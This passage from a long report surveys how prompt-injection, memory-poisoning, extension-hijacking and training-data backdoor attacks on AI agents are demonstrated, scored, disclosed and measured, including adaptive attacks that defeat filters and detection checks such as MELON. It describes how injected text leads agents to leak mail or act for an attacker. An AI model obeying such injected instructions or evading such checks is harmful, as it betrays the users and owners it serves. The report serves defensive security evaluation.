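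The researchers used only their own accounts. Launching other apps worked only on Android. Some users' calendars don't accept invitations from strangers, though the paper argues that many likely attackers, such as a spouse or a boss, are not strangers. It counts 14 attack scenarios, but the evidence for them is uneven. For the disinformation attack it relies on an earlier blog post by someone else, and it describes an email worm only as something attackers could build.

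Unusually, the paper also gives each attack a risk score, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. The impact of an attack is its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. By the paper's description, most of the attacks would score as follows:

- Equipment: 3, because a laptop is enough.
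- Expertise: 2, for someone with a computing degree.
- Window of opportunity: 3, because the attack can happen at any time.
- Knowledge: 2, because the attacker needs the victim's email address.
- Preparation: 3, for less than a day.
- User interaction: 2, because the victim only has to do something routine.

> (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Opening the windows has a critical impact on privacy because someone could photograph the victim at home, so the combined risk is also critical.

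The word "likely" is misleading here because the six scores measure how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry it out. An owner therefore could not use the result in the cost formula of Raff and colleagues as the share of inputs that are attacks. A small change in the scores can also change the category. If a stricter calendar setting lowered the window of opportunity score to 2, the average would be 2.33 and the attack would only be "likely".

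The researchers then scored the attacks again, assuming that Google had added several defences. The average fell to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below 1.2, where "unlikely" ends. The new scores are based on a judgement about what an attacker would need, such as months of preparation, rather than on attacks against a defended system. The paper also reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but it lists only 10 out of 14 at that level, or 71%. Counting the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it, would give 11 out of 15, or 73%.

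Even so, the scoring improves on a plain account of an attack, because a reader who disagrees with a number can change it and see how that affects the rest.

Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. Its statement in the paper calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's product.

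### Four publications in July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) grouped four pieces of research from July 2026. Adversa AI, a security company, described them in its digest *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) as "working exploits against production agents", but that description fits only some of them.

| Research | What it showed | Attacker's access | What the researchers tested |
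|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome | Another extension can start Claude's built-in tasks | An extension in the victim's browser that can run scripts on claude.ai | A released product |
| A paper on agents' memory | One email can plant a false memory | Can email the victim | An agent connected to a test inbox |
| Semgrep on poisoned models | Ten training examples can make a model write insecure code | Can retrain a model and get others to use it | A model the researchers had altered |
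| PromptArmor on connectors | The tools available to assistants change constantly | None | No attack, only a survey |

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in accounts where the user is already logged in. In April 2026 the security company LayerX showed that another extension could give it instructions, an attack called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic then limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold found that another extension could still start these tasks by faking a click, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a click came from a person. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed the flaw.

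By default, the user still has to approve the task, and it runs silently only if the user has turned on the setting "Act without asking". An extension can do this only if it can run scripts on Claude's website, so The Next Web's claim that any extension could do it is too broad. The harm is also less clear than the headlines suggest, because The Hacker News describes how an attacker could make Claude read the mail but not how the mail would then reach the attacker.

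Manifold's work treats other software in the same browser as a possible attacker, and this threat seems to affect more than one company's product. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in five browser products, including Chrome and Edge. Researchers presented another attack, with more harmful results, at the Black Hat security conference. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a single request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the victim's Gmail, share their Google Drive and hand over their Slack account.

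The Next Web doesn't name the paper on memory, but two papers from that month explain how such attacks work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Much of the earlier work on such attacks assumed that the attacker could use the agent or write to its memory directly.

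In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker one email and no feedback. They count an attack as successful only if the agent stores a false memory, reveals nothing to the user and later acts on it. With OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases when the agent checked the mail in the background. Simple handwritten emails never worked on GPT-5.4, so the researchers had to train another model to write better ones.

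The victim's behaviour also made a large difference. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox and told the agent to list everything it had done, complete successes fell to 1 in 56. The agent still stored the false memory in 38 cases, but its reply usually revealed this.

Semgrep's experiment used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. In about an hour and for less than £75, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues retrained it to add a hidden security hole to the code it wrote. Those figures don't include the time or money needed to get a company to use the model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that retraining produces a new file with a different digital fingerprint, so anyone who checks that they have the original release is safe.

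This is a fair objection to the attack as Semgrep staged it, but companies don't always check. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which an altered model on a public download site looked just like the real one. The fingerprint also doesn't help if an attacker poisoned the original release's training data. OATML's *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in both a small model and one trained on over 20 times as much data. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

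The two sides also disagree about detection. Semgrep's researchers say a public model gives its users "almost no ability to predict its behavior". flyingpenguin replies that having the weights makes inspection possible, and cites Anthropic's near-perfect results in detecting hidden behaviours from a model's internal activity. However, Anthropic had built those models for the experiment, and a criminal's model might not show the same signs.

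PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. In six weeks, 931 of them changed, and vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. Most of the form is blank for this study because there was no attack. The study may still be the most useful of the four to an assistant's owner, because a threat model that lists the assistant's tools can go out of date without the owner changing anything.

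### How a demonstration becomes a catalogue entry

Turning a demonstration into a catalogue entry means giving each of its steps a general label, as in ATLAS's case studies. Reddy and Gujral did the same for EchoLeak, matching each step to two OWASP lists and to the security controls that NIST publishes for US government systems. For example, they labelled the retrieval of an outsider's email during an internal query as excessive agency and matched it to least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs.

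With these labels, an owner who has never used Copilot can look up which controls might have stopped a similar attack, but the labels lose some of the detail on which the attack depended. The last step worked because a list of approved addresses included a service that would fetch any page. In OWASP's list for language models, this step falls under insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure, and neither label would prompt another owner to check their own list of approved addresses. OWASP's list for web applications has a closer label, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address for them. An owner who looked only at the AI labels would miss it. The labels also leave out how many tries the researchers needed and whether the vendor has fixed the flaw.

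The label given to an attack can lead readers to the wrong remedy. According to The Hacker News, Manifold classifies its attack on Claude for Chrome as indirect prompt injection. But the attacker writes no text and only chooses among prompts that Anthropic wrote. Someone looking up defences against prompt injection would find advice on filtering text and separating it from instructions, which would not have helped. Manifold's proposed fix is one line of code that rejects fake clicks. A better label is the older term LayerX used for the earlier flaw, confused deputy, which means a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

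An owner can avoid most of these losses by keeping the completed form together with the framework's label.

### Reporting flaws to vendors

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. Nassi and colleagues told Google about their attacks on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and had defences in place before the paper came out in August. EchoLeak took about five months from discovery to publication.

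Disclosure went less smoothly with Claude for Chrome. Manifold reported two flaws on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day, then closed both reports, saying that the still-open ClaudeBleed report already covered the fake clicks. The code was unchanged eight releases later, and the details became public in July without a fix. Publishing them at that point helped potential attackers, but users also learned that they should turn off "Act without asking" and review their other extensions.

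The other flaw was that a setting in the web address of Claude's side panel can turn off the approval step. Anthropic closed this report because only its own extension can set the address. Manifold accepted that nobody could exploit the flaw directly, but wanted it fixed in case another bug exposed it.

Software companies designed these procedures for ordinary bugs. A bug in a particular product gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of flaws, and often a CVSS severity score from 0 to 10. The vendor then releases a corrected version. Prompt injection fits this system poorly for several reasons.

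Prompt injection has no faulty line of code that a vendor can correct. The vendor can block one phrasing or one way of getting data out, but the model may still follow the next injected instruction.

Severity also depends on what an assistant can reach and how its user has set it up. Manifold scored the fake clicks 7.7 by default and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and the US vulnerability database scored it 7.5, although both described a leak that needed no action from the user. An owner who fixes only flaws scoring 9 or more would have fixed EchoLeak if they used Microsoft's score, but not if they used the database's.

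Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, so customers have no new version to install and can't easily check the fix. In other cases it isn't clear which vendor is responsible. Zhang and colleagues' memory attack works on several agents and on models from several companies, and they plan to report it to the developers of the agents and the models. Semgrep's researchers made their poisoned model themselves, so they had no vendor to notify.

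The CVE system works better when an injection causes something that ordinary code should have prevented. Adversa AI lists a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, in which hidden text on a web page made the tool rewrite its own settings and start a program controlled by the attacker. That flaw received a CVE number and a fixed version. The fake clicks seem just as suitable for a CVE number, because the missing check would be ordinary code and the attack works whichever Claude model the user chooses, but The Hacker News had found no CVE number for them as of 14 July. An owner who searches only the CVE register will therefore miss some flaws that belong there, as well as many that don't fit.

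### Criticisms of demonstrations

Critics often say that researchers stage their attacks under favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues used invented users on isolated machines and left out spam filtering, so their results don't reflect how many of the emails a filter would have stopped. They reply that checks on a sender's identity can't determine whether an agent should remember what an email contains, and that an attacker might write from a hacked account. This is a good argument for protecting the memory itself, but it doesn't show how often the attack would work in practice. The experiment that The Next Web describes is more realistic on this point, because its emails got through the inbox's normal spam filters. Some staging is unavoidable, because researchers can't ethically test attacks on strangers.

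Many of the publishers are security companies with products to sell. Adversa AI includes its own attack in its resource list and offers readers a demo, and AISLE presents its work on poisoned models as a reason to trust its platform. Their findings can still be true, and outsiders can check a demonstration more easily than most marketing, as The Hacker News did by reading the extension's code. The commercial motive probably affects which results get published more than whether they are accurate. A company gains little by announcing that an attack failed, so nobody can estimate a success rate by counting published attacks.

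It may also affect the wording. Adversa AI says all four July attacks came in through content the agent read, "not code the attacker ran", but a malicious extension is code the attacker runs, and Semgrep's attack came through training. Adversa AI's description of the four also counts the fake clicks twice and leaves out the poisoned model.

Demonstrations can draw attention to vivid attacks at the expense of more important ones. A calendar invitation that causes windows to open is easier to remember than 1,686 new tools. Nassi and colleagues say they want to change the industry's mind, and hope their paper will have the effect of the 2015 remote attack on a Jeep. They were arguing against the belief that such attacks require experts and expensive equipment, and a single cheap attack that works is enough to refute it, even if the attack is theatrical. But that attack is a poor guide to priorities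 for a company whose assistant cannot open windows.

The most serious criticism is that publishing attacks helps criminals. Greshake and colleagues released all their attack prompts, and Torres and colleagues plan to release their toolkit. The usual reply is that defenders need working attacks to test their systems, and that vendors can fix the flaws before publication, as Google did. This is convincing for a service that one company runs and can update for everyone, but less so for agents that people install themselves, because some will keep running old versions. It was also less convincing in 2023, when Greshake and colleagues wrote that effective defences were lacking. Their attacks needed little technical skill, so a capable criminal might have worked them out anyway, but publishing the exact prompts also made the attacks available to people who could not have.

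## Experiments in which the assumed attacker changes the result

An experiment can measure how often attacks succeed, unlike a collection of published demonstrations, because the researchers attack a defended system many times and count every attempt. But the success rate depends on what they let the attacker know, see and try. Changing those assumptions raised the rate from 1% to 99% for at least one published defence.

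### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Many experiments on prompt injection use the test *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. Each contains invented data and tools that an agent can use.

A user task is an honest request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is something an attacker wants, such as having a security code sent to their own address. Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9:

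> 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

The US AI Safety Institute has since extended the test for a joint exercise with its UK counterpart, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* puts the number of pairs at over 900.

In each case the software places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and the agent works on the user's request. Ordinary code then inspects the result, for example by checking whether the agent sent the security code. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

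- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

A reader needs the utility figures as well as the attack success rate, because an agent that refused every request would be perfectly secure.

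In AgentDojo's threat model, the attacker's text sits where the agent will come across it during the task, so the success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it. The standard attack is a fixed message that addresses the model and the user by name and tells the agent to do something else first. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the names in tests on GPT-4o. The attack worked in 45.8% of cases with neutral wording, 47.7% with both names correct, and 23.2% with the wrong user's name. An attacker who isn't sure of the names would therefore do better to leave them out, and the system's owner gains very little by keeping them secret.

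Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on fixed attacks because it is "extremely easy" to build a weak defence that stops any particular one. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks tailored to each defence. Researchers often added none and reported how their defences did against the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

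Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 defences and attacked each with methods adjusted to it. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the others mainly deal with prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- Prompting: Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from outsiders' text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outsiders' text, and RPO adds specially optimised wording to the prompt.
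- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to block suspicious text.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

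The paper defines three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, and black-box with the outputs alone.

It also uses four families of attack, all of which repeatedly propose texts, score them and keep the best. Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which changes to the text are likely to help. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth family relies on people, over 500 of whom took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

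The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Few of these results depended on white-box access, because the researchers used gradients only against RPO.

The clearest comparison uses both the standard fixed message and the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table shows attack success rates for agents running on two models.

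| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

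The fixed message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model with that message would have received a perfect score.

Nasr and colleagues report that, against the two prompting defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the search more than 95%. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Fixed attacks succeeded only 5% of the time on that model without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success rate by just two percentage points. The claim of more than 95% doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

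The researchers also say that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini, but Spotlighting seems to have cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since they report that the search's results vary a lot between runs.

The fixed and search columns differ in the number of attempts as well as in whether the attacker adapts. The fixed attack used one message for each case, while the search could try up to 800 and needed only one success, so part of the search's advantage comes from having more attempts.

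A test on MELON shows more clearly how an attacker's knowledge of a defence changes the result. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, an outsider's text probably caused it, not the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, a search for attacks that used no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of cases. When the researchers told the attacking model how MELON works, it soon learned to write instructions that apply only if the agent is not summarising, and success rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but anyone can learn how MELON works from the paper on it.

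### What the contest measured

In 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the search program attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the contestants because it sets a group's combined results against a single run of the program. Of the three contestants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

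How effective a defense looks in the contest also depends on what the researchers count. In one AgentDojo scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of contestants' submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. That is a reduction of about 96% in the attackers' success rate, a useful figure for an owner who expects occasional careless attempts. For an owner who expects somebody to keep trying, it matters more that some submissions still worked.

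Even the rate per submission is hard to interpret because contestants varied so much in skill. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the agent easier to fool, but the contest's design doesn't rule out the possibility that contestants were more practised or more motivated when they attempted the defended version.

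Contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool use after each attempt, an advantage that a stranger with an email account lacks. However, they were not told which defence they were facing.

### Why a fixed procedure is not enough

In 2017, almost no papers on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples tested their defences with adaptive attacks. By 2020, nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 of the newer defences, chosen from leading conferences, whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attackers. They reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had reported. They used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

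In many cases the developers had reused an attack that somebody else had adapted to an earlier defence. The attack was called adaptive, but it had not been adapted to the defence being tested.

One of the 13, k-Winners Take All, shows how this goes wrong. Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient, which measures how the output changes with each pixel, to alter the image in small steps in the most damaging direction. k-Winners Take All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so the gradient is no longer a useful guide. Gradient attacks fail, but there may still be adversarial examples nearby. Where gradients were unhelpful, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes did better with methods that only query the model, as a black-box attacker would. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model,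 can use those methods too, so a white-box test that tries only gradient attacks is weaker than its label suggests.

Some other defences combined several components, of which only one or two mattered, and the researchers attacked those directly. To get past defences that tried to detect adversarial examples, they could alter an image until the network's internal response to it resembled its response to a real image of another class. No single strategy would have worked against all 13.

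This is a problem for any evaluation that follows a fixed procedure, even a good one. If a checklist asked whether the developer had tested a defence with an adaptive attack, nearly all of the 13 teams could have answered yes. The useful test is an attack designed around the defence's particular claim and mechanism, and nobody can specify that attack before seeing the defence. A fixed procedure is still worth running because a failure is informative, but a pass may mean only that the defence differs from the ones the procedure was designed to break.

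Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". The later experiments weaken that conclusion but do not quite refute it. In 2025 a single search program beat most of the defences it was tested against, but Nasr and colleagues, who include Tramèr, still picked a suitable method for each defence, adjusted the scoring for some, and checked all the successes by hand. In one case the attacking model had learned to score well by repeating a phrase many times, so its score was not evidence about the defence.

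### Attacks designed by AI

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures progress towards automating attacks. Language models were given 75 defences for image classifiers and asked to write attacks without help. Of these defences, 24 are real ideas that teachers rewrote as clean, simple code for a self-study course. The other 51 are the messy code that researchers published with their papers. An attack succeeded if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

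| Model | Classroom-style defences broken | Researchers' own code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (22%) |

The paper gives the last column as 13% and 21%, which don't quite match its counts. The two models did far better on the classroom versions, but someone who chose an automated attacker by its classroom score would have picked the one that was worse on real code.

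None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The strength of the defences had little to do with it. If a company has an AI attack its system and the AI fails, the company should therefore find out why before treating the result as evidence that the system is secure.

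These models are several generations old, and newer scores are hard to find. Current models probably do much better, especially with outdated code. The benchmark is better evidence of the gap between exercises and real systems than of what AI can do today.

Automated attackers for prompt injection now need few enough resources to be built into a standard test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentDojo's fixed messages with a language model that writes new ones. This attacker is much weaker than the one in the 2025 study. It isn't told which defence is in place or what the user will ask, and its only feedback is how often each message worked. It gets six rounds of rewriting for each goal, and a single message has to work across many user requests.

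It still raised the success rate against many defences. The results for PIGuard, the filter that did best in the 2025 study, show how far one defence's score can move:

| Assumed attacker | Agent's model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a fixed message | GPT-4o-mini | 0% |
| Rewrites six times, sees only successes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% |
| Rewrites six times, sees only successes | GPT-4o-mini | 28% |
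| Searches with up to 800 queries, sees the agent's outputs and the filter's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and the attacker in the 2025 study could write a separate message for each case. But the first and third rows use the same model, so the rise from 0% to 28% comes from the attack. AutoDojo has two authors who also helped build PIGuard and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

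Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks on this basis. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified everything, as in a request to change an address to one given in full. The rate was 54.2% when the user left the action itself open, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection in a to-do list can be written as just another item, so a filter that looks for orders won't detect it.

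The attack success rate against the customer-service assistant is probably nearer the higher figure than the average for the whole test, because "Handle this complaint" leaves the action open and a complaint is expected to contain requests. A few defences that restrict what the agent can do resisted the attacks much better, although most made it less useful.

### One try and a hundred tries

A developer might report that 2% of injections succeed. If an attacker can keep trying and each try is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries, each with probability p, is:

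> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.02, that gives 18% after 10 tries, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100.

Some developers now publish results for repeated tries in their system cards, which describe a new model's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's figures for Anthropic's model after 1, 10 and 100 tries. The news site VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operates a computer through its graphical interface. The Japanese site TechFeed covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on a newer benchmark. The last column shows the success rate the formula would predict from the rate for one try.

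| Model | One try | Repeated tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The success rate rises with more attempts in every row, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, a 2% average could mean that the attack always works in 2% of situations and never in the rest. A hundred tries at each situation would then succeed only in that same 2%.

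The figures for Opus 4.5 lie between that extreme and full independence. If every attack failed in 37% of situations, and each try in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one try, about 34% after 10 and about 63% after 100. These rates are very close to what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers about as well, so this isn't a measurement. If it is roughly right, an owner would learn more from knowing which situations are vulnerable than from the average success rate.

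Outside a test, attempts also depend on one another in other ways. An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed later, while one who resends the same text mostly gets the same result. Failed attempts may also alert the target's owner, who can block the sender. Some attackers don't need to try the same target twice. Someone who sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, with a 2% chance of success at each, can expect about 20 successes whether or not the results are independent.

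The setting can matter even more than the number of tries. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, but on the graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th try even with Anthropic's added safeguards. A single figure for Opus 4.6 would not help someone choose between those two uses.

The type of attack makes a similar difference. The newer benchmark has 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely, and these succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of single tries. An adaptive attack tool in a coding environment succeeded in 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The tasks also differ, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap.

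The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, and Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 on the newer benchmark is a fair comparison because both models took the same test. Still, if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result also covers only the attackers who took part. TechFeed notes that the newer benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had almost saturated. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks always partly reflects the set's age.

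### Whether the attackers are too strong

Nasr and colleagues say they were studying whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. This is their answer to the common objection that nobody will attack an ordinary company with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of its defences. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle but accept that a defence may rely on an attack being too expensive, as encryption does. A defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors doesn't meet that standard.

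Their own results also suggest that the attackers need fewer resources than the objection implies. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically took 14 queries to find its first successful attack. The PIGuard filter roughly tripled that number to 46, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few owners would accept.

The objection is stronger when applied to feedback. The search could read the agent's outputs, which a stranger who emails a company usually can't. If the company uses a public model and a public filter, the stranger can practise on a copy, but the copy will lack the company's own prompt and tools. AutoDojo's attacker is more realistic because it sees only successes, and Ma and colleagues offer it partly as an alternative to what they describe as white-box attacks with full knowledge. That description overstates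 the attacker's knowledge in the earlier AgentDojo tests, which never used the agent's parameters. AutoDojo also favours the attacker by assuming that nobody notices the failed attempts and changes the defence between rounds.

An owner can use both kinds of result. If a very strong attacker succeeds, the defence shouldn't be the only thing protecting customer records from a stranger's email. If a weak attacker rarely succeeds, the defence may still be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attacks. But neither success rate shows how often attacks will happen, and a filter that would fail after 46 attempts may run for years without anyone making that many.

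## Practitioner surveys and records of real attacks

Researchers need evidence from outside the laboratory to learn how often attackers target AI systems and what they try. They can ask companies what outsiders can reach in their AI systems, or look for traces of real attacks. There is little evidence of either kind, and the best survey dates from before agents became common.

### What outsiders can reach

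Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry, excluding people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, send inputs to the model, see its outputs or obtain its parameters.

The two common arrangements were letting outsiders send inputs and see outputs (32.8% of cases) and giving them no access (25.1%). About a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions. Among those who answered all four, the shares were about 44% and 33%.

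From such answers the researchers worked out how many systems gave outsiders the access that each well-known attack needs.

| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Send inputs and obtain the parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Send inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Send inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Planting a hidden behaviour through the training data | Change training data and later send inputs | 4.7% |

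These are systems where an attacker could make the attempt. Nobody tested whether it would succeed.

Research on poisoning often assumed more access than companies gave. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker change 10% to 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources. The 10% to 30% range was the rarest, at under 10.7% of respondents. About 20% used a smaller share of public data, up to 30% used a larger share, and 30% used none.

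This mismatch is weaker evidence against the poisoning papers than it looks. An attack that needs 10% of the data also works on a company that takes 80% of its data from public sources, so up to 41% of respondents used enough public data. But a single attacker rarely controls all the public data a company uses. The percentage may also be the wrong measure for language models, since OATML found that 250 documents were enough to poison both a small model and a much larger one.

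Query limits show a similar pattern. Most of the black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 15.6% allowed fewer than 100 and 15.5% set no limit. Reducing an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would therefore bring only about another 5% of these systems within reach. Reducing it further to a handful could add up to 15.6% more.

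Respondents' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant relationship with how much access their systems gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine the level of access instead. If so, many companies have decided what attackers can do without thinking of it that way, and writing a threat model would at least make the decision explicit.

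The survey is limited because respondents described their own systems, most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and the 4.1% figure represents about 11 people.

A bigger problem with using the survey today is that its questions suit a model that people query directly. The owner of the email assistant might answer that outsiders cannot query the model because only staff can log in, yet any stranger's email can end up in the prompt. A survey of agents would need to ask who can get text into the prompt and what the model's tools can do.

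*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of what practitioners worry about. It draws on interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The interviewers presented five risks of language models, including invented information and leaked data. They deliberately left out prompt injection and poisoning, which are methods of attack rather than consequences, but participants kept bringing them up.

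Practitioners were less concerned a few years earlier. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects the surveys available at the time. In a 2020 survey covering 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. The paper summarises the general view of countermeasures in another survey, from 2022, as "Why do so?" Awareness has probably grown since, but the comparison is loose because the earlier studies included many developers, while the 2026 participants were security staff who already used language models.

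### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked at technology companies, thought practitioners had reasonable grounds for their indifference. Much of the research concerned attacks that use a model's gradient. They argued, with three case studies, that real attackers use simpler methods because these take fewer resources and work well enough.

The first describes how Facebook handles a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. Many research papers would model this as one classifier that looks at the image and tells the spammer whether it passed. Facebook has four layers:

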